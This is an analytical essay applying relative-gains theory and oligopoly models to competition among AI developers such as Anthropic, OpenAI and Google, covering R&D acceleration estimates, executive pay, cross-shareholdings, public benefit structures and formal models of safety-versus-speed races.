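In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno looked for such concern between close allies by studying how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in the late 1980s. The cases involved advanced technology, where an early lead in know-how might be hard to reverse. American officials worried that Japan would gain more from jointly developing the FSX fighter, so they renegotiated the agreement to protect American technology and secure a share of the work. They also pressed Japan to open government satellite purchases to foreign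 makers. But the administration largely declined American companies' requests for support for high-definition television, despite similar fears in Washington about Japan's lead.

Mastanduno's cases show that a government can worry about relative gains without acting on them. The officials who opposed helping the television industry believed in leaving such matters to the market, and they had enough influence to prevail. An AI company may be similarly divided if its research staff want to withhold a technique that its sales staff want to license.

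Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examines trade with more dangerous partners. Britain kept trading with Germany in the years before the First World War, and the United States kept trading with Japan for most of the period before Pearl Harbor. In both cases the trade helped a country that many officials saw as a likely opponent. One explanation Liberman considered is that, because there were several great powers, a state that gave up trade with a rival would have lost income while other countries replaced it as suppliers. This resembles Snidal's argument about the number of states, though here the trade continues because refusing it would do the rival little harm.

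These studies support Powell's approach better than the idea that every state has a fixed k. Governments objected to a partner's gains in some technologies and tolerated larger gains by more dangerous rivals. But the cases are few, and the researchers had to judge from documents and statements how much officials expected to lose. The governments in Liberman's cases may also have misjudged the danger.

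### What companies have instead of force

In Powell's model, force matters because it lets the state that is ahead turn its advantage into a loss for the other. B can't use force against A, but companies have lawful ways to do the same. B can cut its prices, outbid A for chips and researchers, stop supplying A with something it needs, or buy A outright.

Each of these costs B something. If B spends $5 million on discounts to win customers worth $3 million, A has little to fear from B's extra money, much as a state has little to fear from a rival's gains when war is expensive. If the discounts cost $1 million, A has good reason to refuse a deal that would give B the money for them. The danger is greatest when customers are hard to win back, because B can then end the discounts and keep the sales.

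American law limits this kind of attack only in part. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, a company that complains of predatory pricing must show that its rival sold below cost and was likely to recover the losses afterwards. The law therefore targets price cuts that are likely to lead to later profit. A company that lost money purely to hurt a rival, with no prospect of earning it back, would probably win if sued.

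Refusing to supply a rival is more like an embargo than a war. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic was apparently willing to give up OpenAI's payments where it thought Claude was helping a competitor's product. A company seeking profit would do the same if it expected continued access to lose it more in later sales than OpenAI was paying.

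### Whether leads last

How much an AI company should worry about a rival's gain depends on whether that gain leads to further gains. The most familiar way this happens is through money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing power, which helps produce better models, which bring in more revenue. Investors may also offer the leader better terms, so that it pays less for each chip than companies with worse prospects.

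The flywheel did not protect OpenAI's lead, although it may now help Anthropic. OpenAI had by far the largest revenue of the specialist AI companies in 2024, but Todd estimated in 2026 that its revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and a rival with a fifth of that revenue grows tenfold, the rival catches up in about eighteen months. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast once it accounted for most of the revenue.

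The market's growth also makes old leads less valuable. Todd estimated that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. When a market grows eightfold in a year, seven eighths of its revenue is new, and a company that was behind can compete for all of that new revenue. Companies that are behind can also buy computing without waiting for AI revenue. Google and Meta can pay for it out of advertising profits, and a start-up can raise the money if investors believe in it.

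User data could also make a lead last. More users give a company more evidence of what works, which helps it improve the product and attract more users. This happened in web search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he treated its much larger supply of user data as an advantage smaller search engines could not match. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

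The evidence that this happens with AI models is weaker. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude throughout the period when Anthropic was growing faster. One possible reason is that developers now train models heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming problems, which requires no users. Data from long professional tasks may also prove more valuable than data from casual chats, in which case the number of users is a poor measure of the advantage.

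Hiring can extend a lead or shrink it. Researchers like to work where the best models and the most computing are, so a leader can recruit more easily. But a researcher who leaves takes a good deal of knowledge along, and California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects documents and code better than it protects a sense of which experiments are worth running. In 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with very large pay offers. A company that can hire from the leader doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader knows. Followers can also copy much of what a leader has released.

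There is no clear evidence that any of these three routes produces the growing yearly loss shown in the bottom row of the table. Money and staff give a leader advantages, but rivals have been able to challenge recent leads in both within a year or two.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in AI might last much longer if better models sped up the research behind the next ones. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

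METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The published estimate relies on an index of many benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

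Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the drop could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

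When AI speeds up some of the work in research, research as a whole speeds up by less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, guessed that AI progress would go 1.75 times as fast if AI made Anthropic's staff work four times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, argued that work other than coding limits how much research gains from faster coding. If a project needs equal time for coding and for waiting on experiments, even instant coding only halves the time it takes. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

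METR measured Anthropic against its own past, so the estimate can't show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google, which also use AI in their research. Suppose company B follows the same path as company A, six months behind. If both double their speed, B is still six months behind, but A's lead in capability has doubled because six months now contain as much progress as a year did before. The lead would also grow in time if A's better models sped up A's research more than B's models sped up B's.

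Unreleased models make that more likely, because a company can use them before competitors can buy or copy them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models made that reading untenable. A rival that sees only released products may therefore underestimate how far behind it is. Companies also act on what they expect. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and a rival that believed this would already have reason to assume a high r.

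Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

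Anthropic had also not been fully open in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from that month. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

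The redactions are evidence that Anthropic thinks its position is worth protecting, and that rivals could use the information to catch up. They don't show why Anthropic wants to protect it. Ordinary companies guard their methods to keep customers, and a company worried about safety might not want to speed up everyone else. Anthropic also gives up little by withholding a few pages, so the redactions are weak evidence that it values being ahead for its own sake.

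### How much a company can lose

Even a lasting lead by a rival threatens a company less than it would a state. A conquered country may lose its government, its territory and many of its people. Companies fail far more often than states disappear, but the people involved usually recover.

Limited liability also limits the owners' losses, since shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Return to the deal worth $10 million to A and $14 million to B, with a k of 3.6. Under the formula, A later loses $14.4 million. But if all of A's later profit is worth only $9 million today, A can't lose more than that, and signing leaves its owners $1 million better off. A weak company may therefore accept a deal that helps a rival drive it out of business, if the immediate payment is large enough. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have a great deal to lose to a rival. Their present profits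 are small or negative, but investors value them mainly for profits they have yet to earn.

A takeover differs from a conquest because the buyer normally has to pay the owners, often more than the market price. A's shareholders may therefore welcome an offer that ends A's independence. Competition authorities can also block a leader from buying its closest rivals, even when the rivals' owners want to sell. The loss of staff is harder to prevent because no court will order researchers to stay. A company can keep its buildings, contracts and computers and still lose the few dozen researchers who know how to build its next model.

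Enforceable contracts can also make an uneven deal less dangerous. When A agrees to share a data centre, it can require B to spend what it saves only on certain products, or claim a share of B's later profit, and sue if B breaks the agreement. Such terms work best when a court can check whether B has kept them. They work poorly for knowledge, because B is unlikely to forget a technique when the contract ends.

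Many shareholders have even less reason to worry about which company is ahead. A pension fund with equal stakes in A and B loses nothing when $10 million of profit moves from one to the other, and it gains from any deal that raises their combined profit. The formula gave A a k of 3.6 by assuming that A's later losses are what matters, but for this fund k is zero. A's founders and employees, who may have most of their wealth and all of their reputation in A, would calculate k quite differently.

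## Owners, managers and investors: who wants rank and who wants profit

Shareholders may disagree about an uneven deal with a rival, but managers usually make the decision. Their pay and ambitions may lead them to treat the rival's profit differently than any shareholder would. A company can therefore act as if rank mattered even when its owners want only profit. Investors who also own part of a rival may not want the company's managers to beat it.

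### Why a profit-seeking owner might want a competitive manager

An owner who wants only profit can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager who wants something else. John Vickers made this argument in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

Suppose two companies each decide how many units to make. The margin on every unit (its price minus its cost) is 12 minus the total number of units. If each company makes 4 units, the margin is 4 and each earns 16. A company that switched to 3 or 5 while the other stayed at 4 would earn less, so two companies that each seek the most profit will both make 4.

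Now suppose A's owner hires a manager who wants to maximize A's profit minus B's, which is a rival weight (w) of −1. If A makes a units and B makes b, the difference in profit is (a − b)(12 − a − b), which equals (12a − a²) − (12b − b²). A's manager controls only the first part, which is highest when a is 6, so A makes 6 units whatever B does. B's best response is to make 3. The margin falls to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9.

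| A's manager maximizes | B's manager maximizes | A makes | B makes | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Profit minus B's profit | Profit | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Profit minus B's profit | Profit minus A's profit | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A's owner doesn't care about rank but gains 2 because A's manager does. The gain comes from B cutting its output to 3 units, which B does only because it believes that A's manager will make 6. B wouldn't believe this of a profit-seeking manager, because once B had cut its output, A would earn more by making 4.5 units (20.25) than by making 6 (18).

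If both owners hire such managers, neither company earns anything. Owners who could choose any rival weight would each choose a much milder one, −1/3 (a k of 0.5 in Grieco's formula), and each company would make 4.5 units and earn 13.5. Both owners would be better off with profit-seeking managers, but if only one switched back, that owner's profit would fall to about 13, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over whom to hire.

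The manager doesn't have to think about the rival. In Vickers's model, managers care about sales as well as profit. A manager who receives the company's profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold would also make 6 units against a profit-seeking B. An outsider who saw only the output could not tell this manager from one who wanted to beat B.

When both companies have the same rival weight w, each makes 12/(3 + w) units. An extra unit from A adds about 12 − 2a − b to A's profit and reduces B's by about b, because it lowers B's margin on every unit. A's manager stops expanding when 12 − 2a − b − wb reaches zero. Setting a equal to b gives 12/(3 + w).

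| Rival weight of both companies | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units each makes | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Profit of each | 0 | 11.5 | 16 | 17.6 | 18 |

At a weight of 1, the companies behave like a single monopolist. Customers do best at −1, where they pay only what the product costs to make.

Hiring a competitive manager works only if B knows what A's manager wants and believes that A's owner won't secretly change the instructions. A published contract or a founder's reputation for hating to lose could convince B.

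The result can reverse if companies compete on price. If A's manager is slow to cut prices, B has less reason to cut its own, and both owners benefit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, companies that compete on quantity behave more competitively than profit-seekers would, while companies that compete on price behave more like a cartel.

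AI companies compete on both price and quantity. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the leading developers were close to a textbook price war, because their prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But developers also have to arrange computing capacity years ahead. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies that fix their capacity before setting prices can reach the same outcome as companies that compete on quantity. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, however much computing it uses. The argument for an aggressive manager therefore seems stronger for decisions about data centres than for monthly prices.

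### Whether rank-seekers outlast profit-seekers

Companies that pursue relative profit might also become common because the others fail. Mark Schaffer made this argument in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989). Suppose companies A and B each make 4 units and earn 16, and A then raises its output to 5. The margin on each unit falls to 3, so A earns 15 and B earns 12. A earns 1 less than before but 3 more than B, so it survives if the market eliminates whichever company earns less.

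In such a contest, no company can do better than a rival with an output of 6. A company that makes 3 earns 9 while the rival earns 18. A company that makes 7 pushes the margin below zero and loses 7 while the rival loses 6.

Fernando Vega-Redondo reached a similar result in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) without assuming that anyone wants to beat a rival. The companies in his model copy whichever output earned the most in the previous round and occasionally try a different one at random. When A makes 5 and earns more than B, B copies A, and each then earns 10. Over time, this copying and experimenting drives output up to 6 each, where profit disappears.

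These results hold only under fairly special conditions. Schaffer's requires companies large enough to hurt one another, and Vega-Redondo's assumes that all companies have the same costs and forget earlier rounds. Carlos Alós-Ferrer found in 2004 that when companies remember more of the past, output levels between those of profit-seekers and rank-seekers can also last, because a company may recall that it earned more when every company produced less.

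Which companies survive also depends on whether they must beat a rival or just earn enough. Suppose a company needs a profit of 10 to stay in business. A rank-seeker earning 18 would outlast a profit-seeker earning 9, but two rank-seekers competing with each other would both fail, while two profit-seekers would both survive. If a profit of 5 is enough, the profit-seeker earning 9 survives too.

The leading AI developers could easily survive one bad year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The need to raise more money may affect developers' behaviour more than the risk of failure does, because investors can compare developers before deciding which to fund.

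The funding terms that Anthropic has disclosed depend on its own results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. Like the sales bonus in Vickers's model, such a target can push a company to expand at its rivals' expense even if neither the investor nor the company cares about rank.

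### Pay that depends on rivals' results

Boards have a good reason to compare their managers' results with those of competitors. If demand for AI doubles, every developer's profit may rise, even a badly run one's. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that comparing people who face the same luck can give a better measure of what each contributed. But a manager whose bonus depends on the company's profit minus its rivals' profit can earn more by hurting the rivals.

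Tying pay to a market-share target has a similar effect. *Organizational design* (2010) treats this as pay that depends on competitors' performance, because a company's market share depends on their sales as well as its own.

In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (1999), Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick tested whether large American companies paid executives for beating rivals. If they did, an executive's pay should fall when rivals do well. Aggarwal and Samwick found that it tended to rise, and that rivals' results affected pay more in more competitive industries. They concluded that boards were using pay to soften competition, much as Sklivas's price-setting owners do.

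A less flattering explanation is that boards reward luck. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that chief executives are paid more when their companies are merely lucky, for instance when a rising oil price lifts an oil company's profit. Rivals share such luck, so executives' pay would rise with rivals' results even if the board had never thought about softening competition. Under either explanation, executives' contracts did not generally reward them for beating rivals.

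AI companies' disclosures about pay look similar. *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report published by KSL, reports that Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly in shares and options. Some of the further shares he was promised in 2026 depend on his staying at the company or on its stock market listing. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that all seven founders receive equal pay and that each owns about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company.

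SpaceX has promised Musk shares if its market value reaches certain levels and it meets other goals, such as settling a million people on Mars. None of these conditions involves a rival. Alphabet, Google's parent, came closer to rewarding performance against rivals in 2022, when it made part of its chief executive's award depend on how its shares performed against those of a hundred large American companies, though most of them don't develop AI models.

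American disclosure rules require detailed pay figures only for top executives, so outsiders know less about how these companies pay other staff. Researchers often receive much of their pay in shares too. Someone with shares in Anthropic gains when investors expect it to earn more. The shares therefore give them a reason to worry about a rival's lead that threatens later profit, but no reason to give up profit just to be ahead.

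However, money may be a weak guide to what the founders want. Gerut estimated that each Anthropic founder's stake could be worth between $21 billion and $30 billion. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, although Anthropic calls the pledge "voluntary, revocable" (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company. People in this position may care less about another billion dollars than about reputation, the company's mission or the pleasure of winning, and pay filings can't show how much they value each.

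### Companies that own part of their rivals

The largest technology companies have invested in developers that compete with one another and, in some cases, with the investors' own models. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg, who cites Anthropic's final prospectus of November 2026. Amazon's stake would rise from 14.6% to 23.6% if it converted all its loan notes into shares. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI* cites Microsoft's annual report, which gives the company's share of OpenAI as 27%. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon owns roughly 5% of OpenAI.

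Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing, as part of a $26 billion sale in which Microsoft also took part. In November 2025, Microsoft had already promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

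| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025, and more at the listing |
| Amazon | Roughly 5% | 14.6% |
| Google | None known | 13.4% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion promised in 2025, and $10 billion at the listing |

A stake in a rival can make the rival weight w positive, because part of the rival's profit goes to the investor. In the two-company market, suppose B owns 13.4% of A, the same share that Google owns of Anthropic, and B's managers treat that share of A's profit as income. B's rival weight is then 0.134, while A still seeks only its own profit.

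| B's stake in A | B makes | A makes | B earns from its own sales | A earns | B's total, with its share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 13.4% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

With a stake of 13.4%, B produces about 9% less and customers pay a margin about 5% higher. But B loses by producing less, because A increases its output to replace part of what B cut. If B's managers had ignored the stake, both companies would have produced 4 units and B would have received 18.1 in total, including its share of A's profit. B's owner should therefore tell its managers to ignore the stake. This is a reason to doubt that Google's stake makes it compete much less hard against Claude. Under price competition, however, A might respond to B's restraint by raising its own prices, which would help B.

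Google's stake in Anthropic would also outweigh only a weak concern for rank. Google gets 13.4% of Anthropic's profit, and other shareholders get the remaining 86.6%. If Google counted each dollar going to those shareholders as a loss of about 15 cents to itself, a rival weight of about −0.15, that loss would cancel its own share of the profit. In Grieco's formula, this corresponds to a k, or sensitivity to gaps in gains, of only 0.18.

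Google has put about $33 billion into Anthropic, including the shares it bought at the listing, which has helped a close competitor buy computing and train models. A company that badly wanted to beat Anthropic for its own sake would probably not have done this. But Google may still care about rank if it worries mainly about OpenAI, since a deal that strengthens both Google and Anthropic improves their position against OpenAI.

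Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls big technology companies' investments in AI developers hedges on their own AI work. Microsoft owns more than a quarter of OpenAI but also invests in Anthropic, and it reported a $3.2 billion gain on the Anthropic investment in a single quarter (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft seems to want a share of the profit whichever developer wins.

Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so they can't use them to make Anthropic compete less hard with them, but they have other forms of influence. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies keep a fee on each sale, which gives them a reason to want Claude to sell well. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and may put their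 own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she led the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

The payments for computing have a different effect. Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment however well Claude sells, so Google has reason to want Anthropic to survive, but that minimum doesn't rise if Claude takes another customer from Gemini. Microsoft would also lose a large customer if its competitor OpenAI failed. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026.

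Nvidia may gain from fiercer competition. Suppose a chip supplier earns 1 on each unit that the two companies make and also owns 5% of both. When they make 4 units each, the supplier receives 8 from chips and 1.6 from its shares, for a total of 9.6. When they make 6 each and earn nothing, it receives 12, all from chips. The supplier would therefore lose money if its stakes led the two companies to hold back.

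### Shareholders who own competing companies

Large investment funds often own shares in most of the companies in an industry, which economists call common ownership. If shareholders with equal stakes in A and B controlled both, they would want each company to treat the other's profit as its own. Each would then make 3 units and earn 18 instead of 16, at customers' expense. Economists disagree about whether common ownership changes how companies behave.

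José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu started much of the argument with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), a study of US airlines. They compared fares on the same routes as the overlap between the airlines' shareholders changed, and estimated that common ownership made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive. But in 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone argued that the result came from changes in the airlines' market shares, which form part of the usual measure of common ownership, and found no evidence that the overlap itself raised fares.

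In a 2021 study of breakfast cereal, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson compared actual prices with what companies would charge if they took their shareholders' other holdings into account. They found that the prices were better explained by each company seeking its own profit.

It is also unclear how a fund would raise prices, since fund managers rarely discuss fares or cereal prices with the companies they own. Miguel Antón and colleagues proposed an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023). They found that in industries where the same investors own competing companies, executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance. Managers with weaker incentives may compete less hard without being asked to.

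This seems less likely to happen at the leading AI companies, because founders have so much control. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet. At Anthropic, a company set up by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Diversified funds may own a large part of these companies and still have little say over how hard they compete.

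### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that allows a company to pursue a stated purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so the directors have considerable freedom in how they balance the three.

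Much depends on who chooses the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a sensible governance body rather than one focused on AI safety.

A non-profit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). In 2024, OpenAI still capped what investors could earn and promised the rest to the non-profit. Korinek and Vipra (2024) took this as a sign that the company was not solely maximizing profit. OpenAI has since replaced the cap with ordinary shares.

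A charitable owner can care a great deal about profit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 and reports that it gave about $41 million in grants that year. Its future giving depends heavily on OpenAI's success. It resembles a founder more than a pension fund in that it can't make up for OpenAI's losses with a rival's gains.

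A public purpose can make a company compete harder or hold back. In the two-company market, suppose A values each dollar buyers save at a third of a dollar of its own profit. Buyers save more when the companies sell more at lower prices. Against a profit-seeking B, A would make 6 units, the same number as if it wanted to maximize its profit minus B's, so B might reasonably think that A was trying to crush it.

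Now suppose A believes that every unit either company sells does harm worth 3. A would make only 2 units and B would respond by making 5. Total output falls from 8 to 7, while A's profit drops from 16 to 10 and B's rises to 25. A has given up 6 in profit to prevent 3 worth of harm, and would do better if it could persuade B to hold back too.

*Incentive schemes as strategic variables* (1995) studies a related case in which the state owns one of two competing companies. It shows that the public can benefit if the state-owned company rewards its manager for a mixture of profit and sales. So even an owner that cares only about the public may want a manager with a different aim.

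A sense of mission can also create a concern for rank. If Anthropic's leaders think that the company at the frontier will set the standards for everyone else, and that they would set better ones than OpenAI, they have a reason to stay ahead even when it reduces their profit. This concern is still induced by a later gain, but the gain is a safer outcome rather than money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its filing that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, so in that case it has both mission and profit reasons to race. But if a rival offered cash in return for a technical lead, a company seeking only profit would accept a large enough payment, while one that distrusted the rival's safety work might refuse any amount.

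## Models of AI races and how much they depend on wanting to beat rivals

In the two-company market, competition could at worst wipe out profits. AI companies that race to develop faster may also take less care over safety, which could lead to a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. Several researchers have modelled such races. If a race in one of these models continues even when the companies don't mind being beaten, profit alone is enough to drive it, whereas a race that stops depends on their wanting to beat rivals.

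### Enmity in the first formal model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave the first formal statement of the problem. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

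In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it wins half the time, and its AI would then be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. Neither team therefore has a reason to change.

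In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
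|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while in this table adding teams makes it more dangerous. The risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

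"Enmity" is a misleading name for e, because a company can have a high e without ill will. A company that would earn nothing if a rival won, and nothing after a disaster, has an e of 1 even if it cares only about profit. If it would earn 40% of what the winner earns when a rival won, its e is 0.6. Only an e above 1, which means a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, requires a motive beyond profit. Armstrong and colleagues left that case out.

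Fear of the disaster itself lowers e. Suppose a company's leaders value winning 1 unit more than losing to a rival, and losing to a rival 9 units more than a disaster. Their e is then 1/10, or 0.1. So leaders who see a disaster only as the end of their company's profits will take more risks than leaders who also expect to be among the victims.

Even slight enmity can leave a large risk when each team knows only its own capability. As enmity (e) approaches 0, the risk for two teams approaches a third rather than zero. If a team took more care, it would often lose to a less capable team that took less, so it keeps skimping on safety even though it barely cares who wins. This reasoning resembles the mission motive at AI companies whose leaders distrust their rivals' safety work.

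The effect of knowing about rivals depends on an extreme assumption, that a team with the slightest lead is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. In their model, learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk, because rivals compete harder if they discover they are close and less if they discover they are far apart.

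### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), the chance of catastrophe depends on how the first company to reach AGI balanced the two. Every company suffers a large loss if a catastrophe occurs, and otherwise the winner takes a prize.

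A simpler race with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Its chance of reaching AGI first is its share of the companies' total speed. If it gets there first, the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals its speed. A winner that avoids catastrophe gains 100. If the winner causes one, every company loses 300, including the winner.

| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | What each expects from racing | What a company expects if it alone drops out |
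|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 11 | −33 |
| 3 | 14% | −14 | −43 |
| 5 | 17% | −33 | −50 |

When three companies race, each expects to lose 14. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but a company that dropped out alone would expect to lose 43, because the others could still cause a catastrophe and it would have no chance of winning the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

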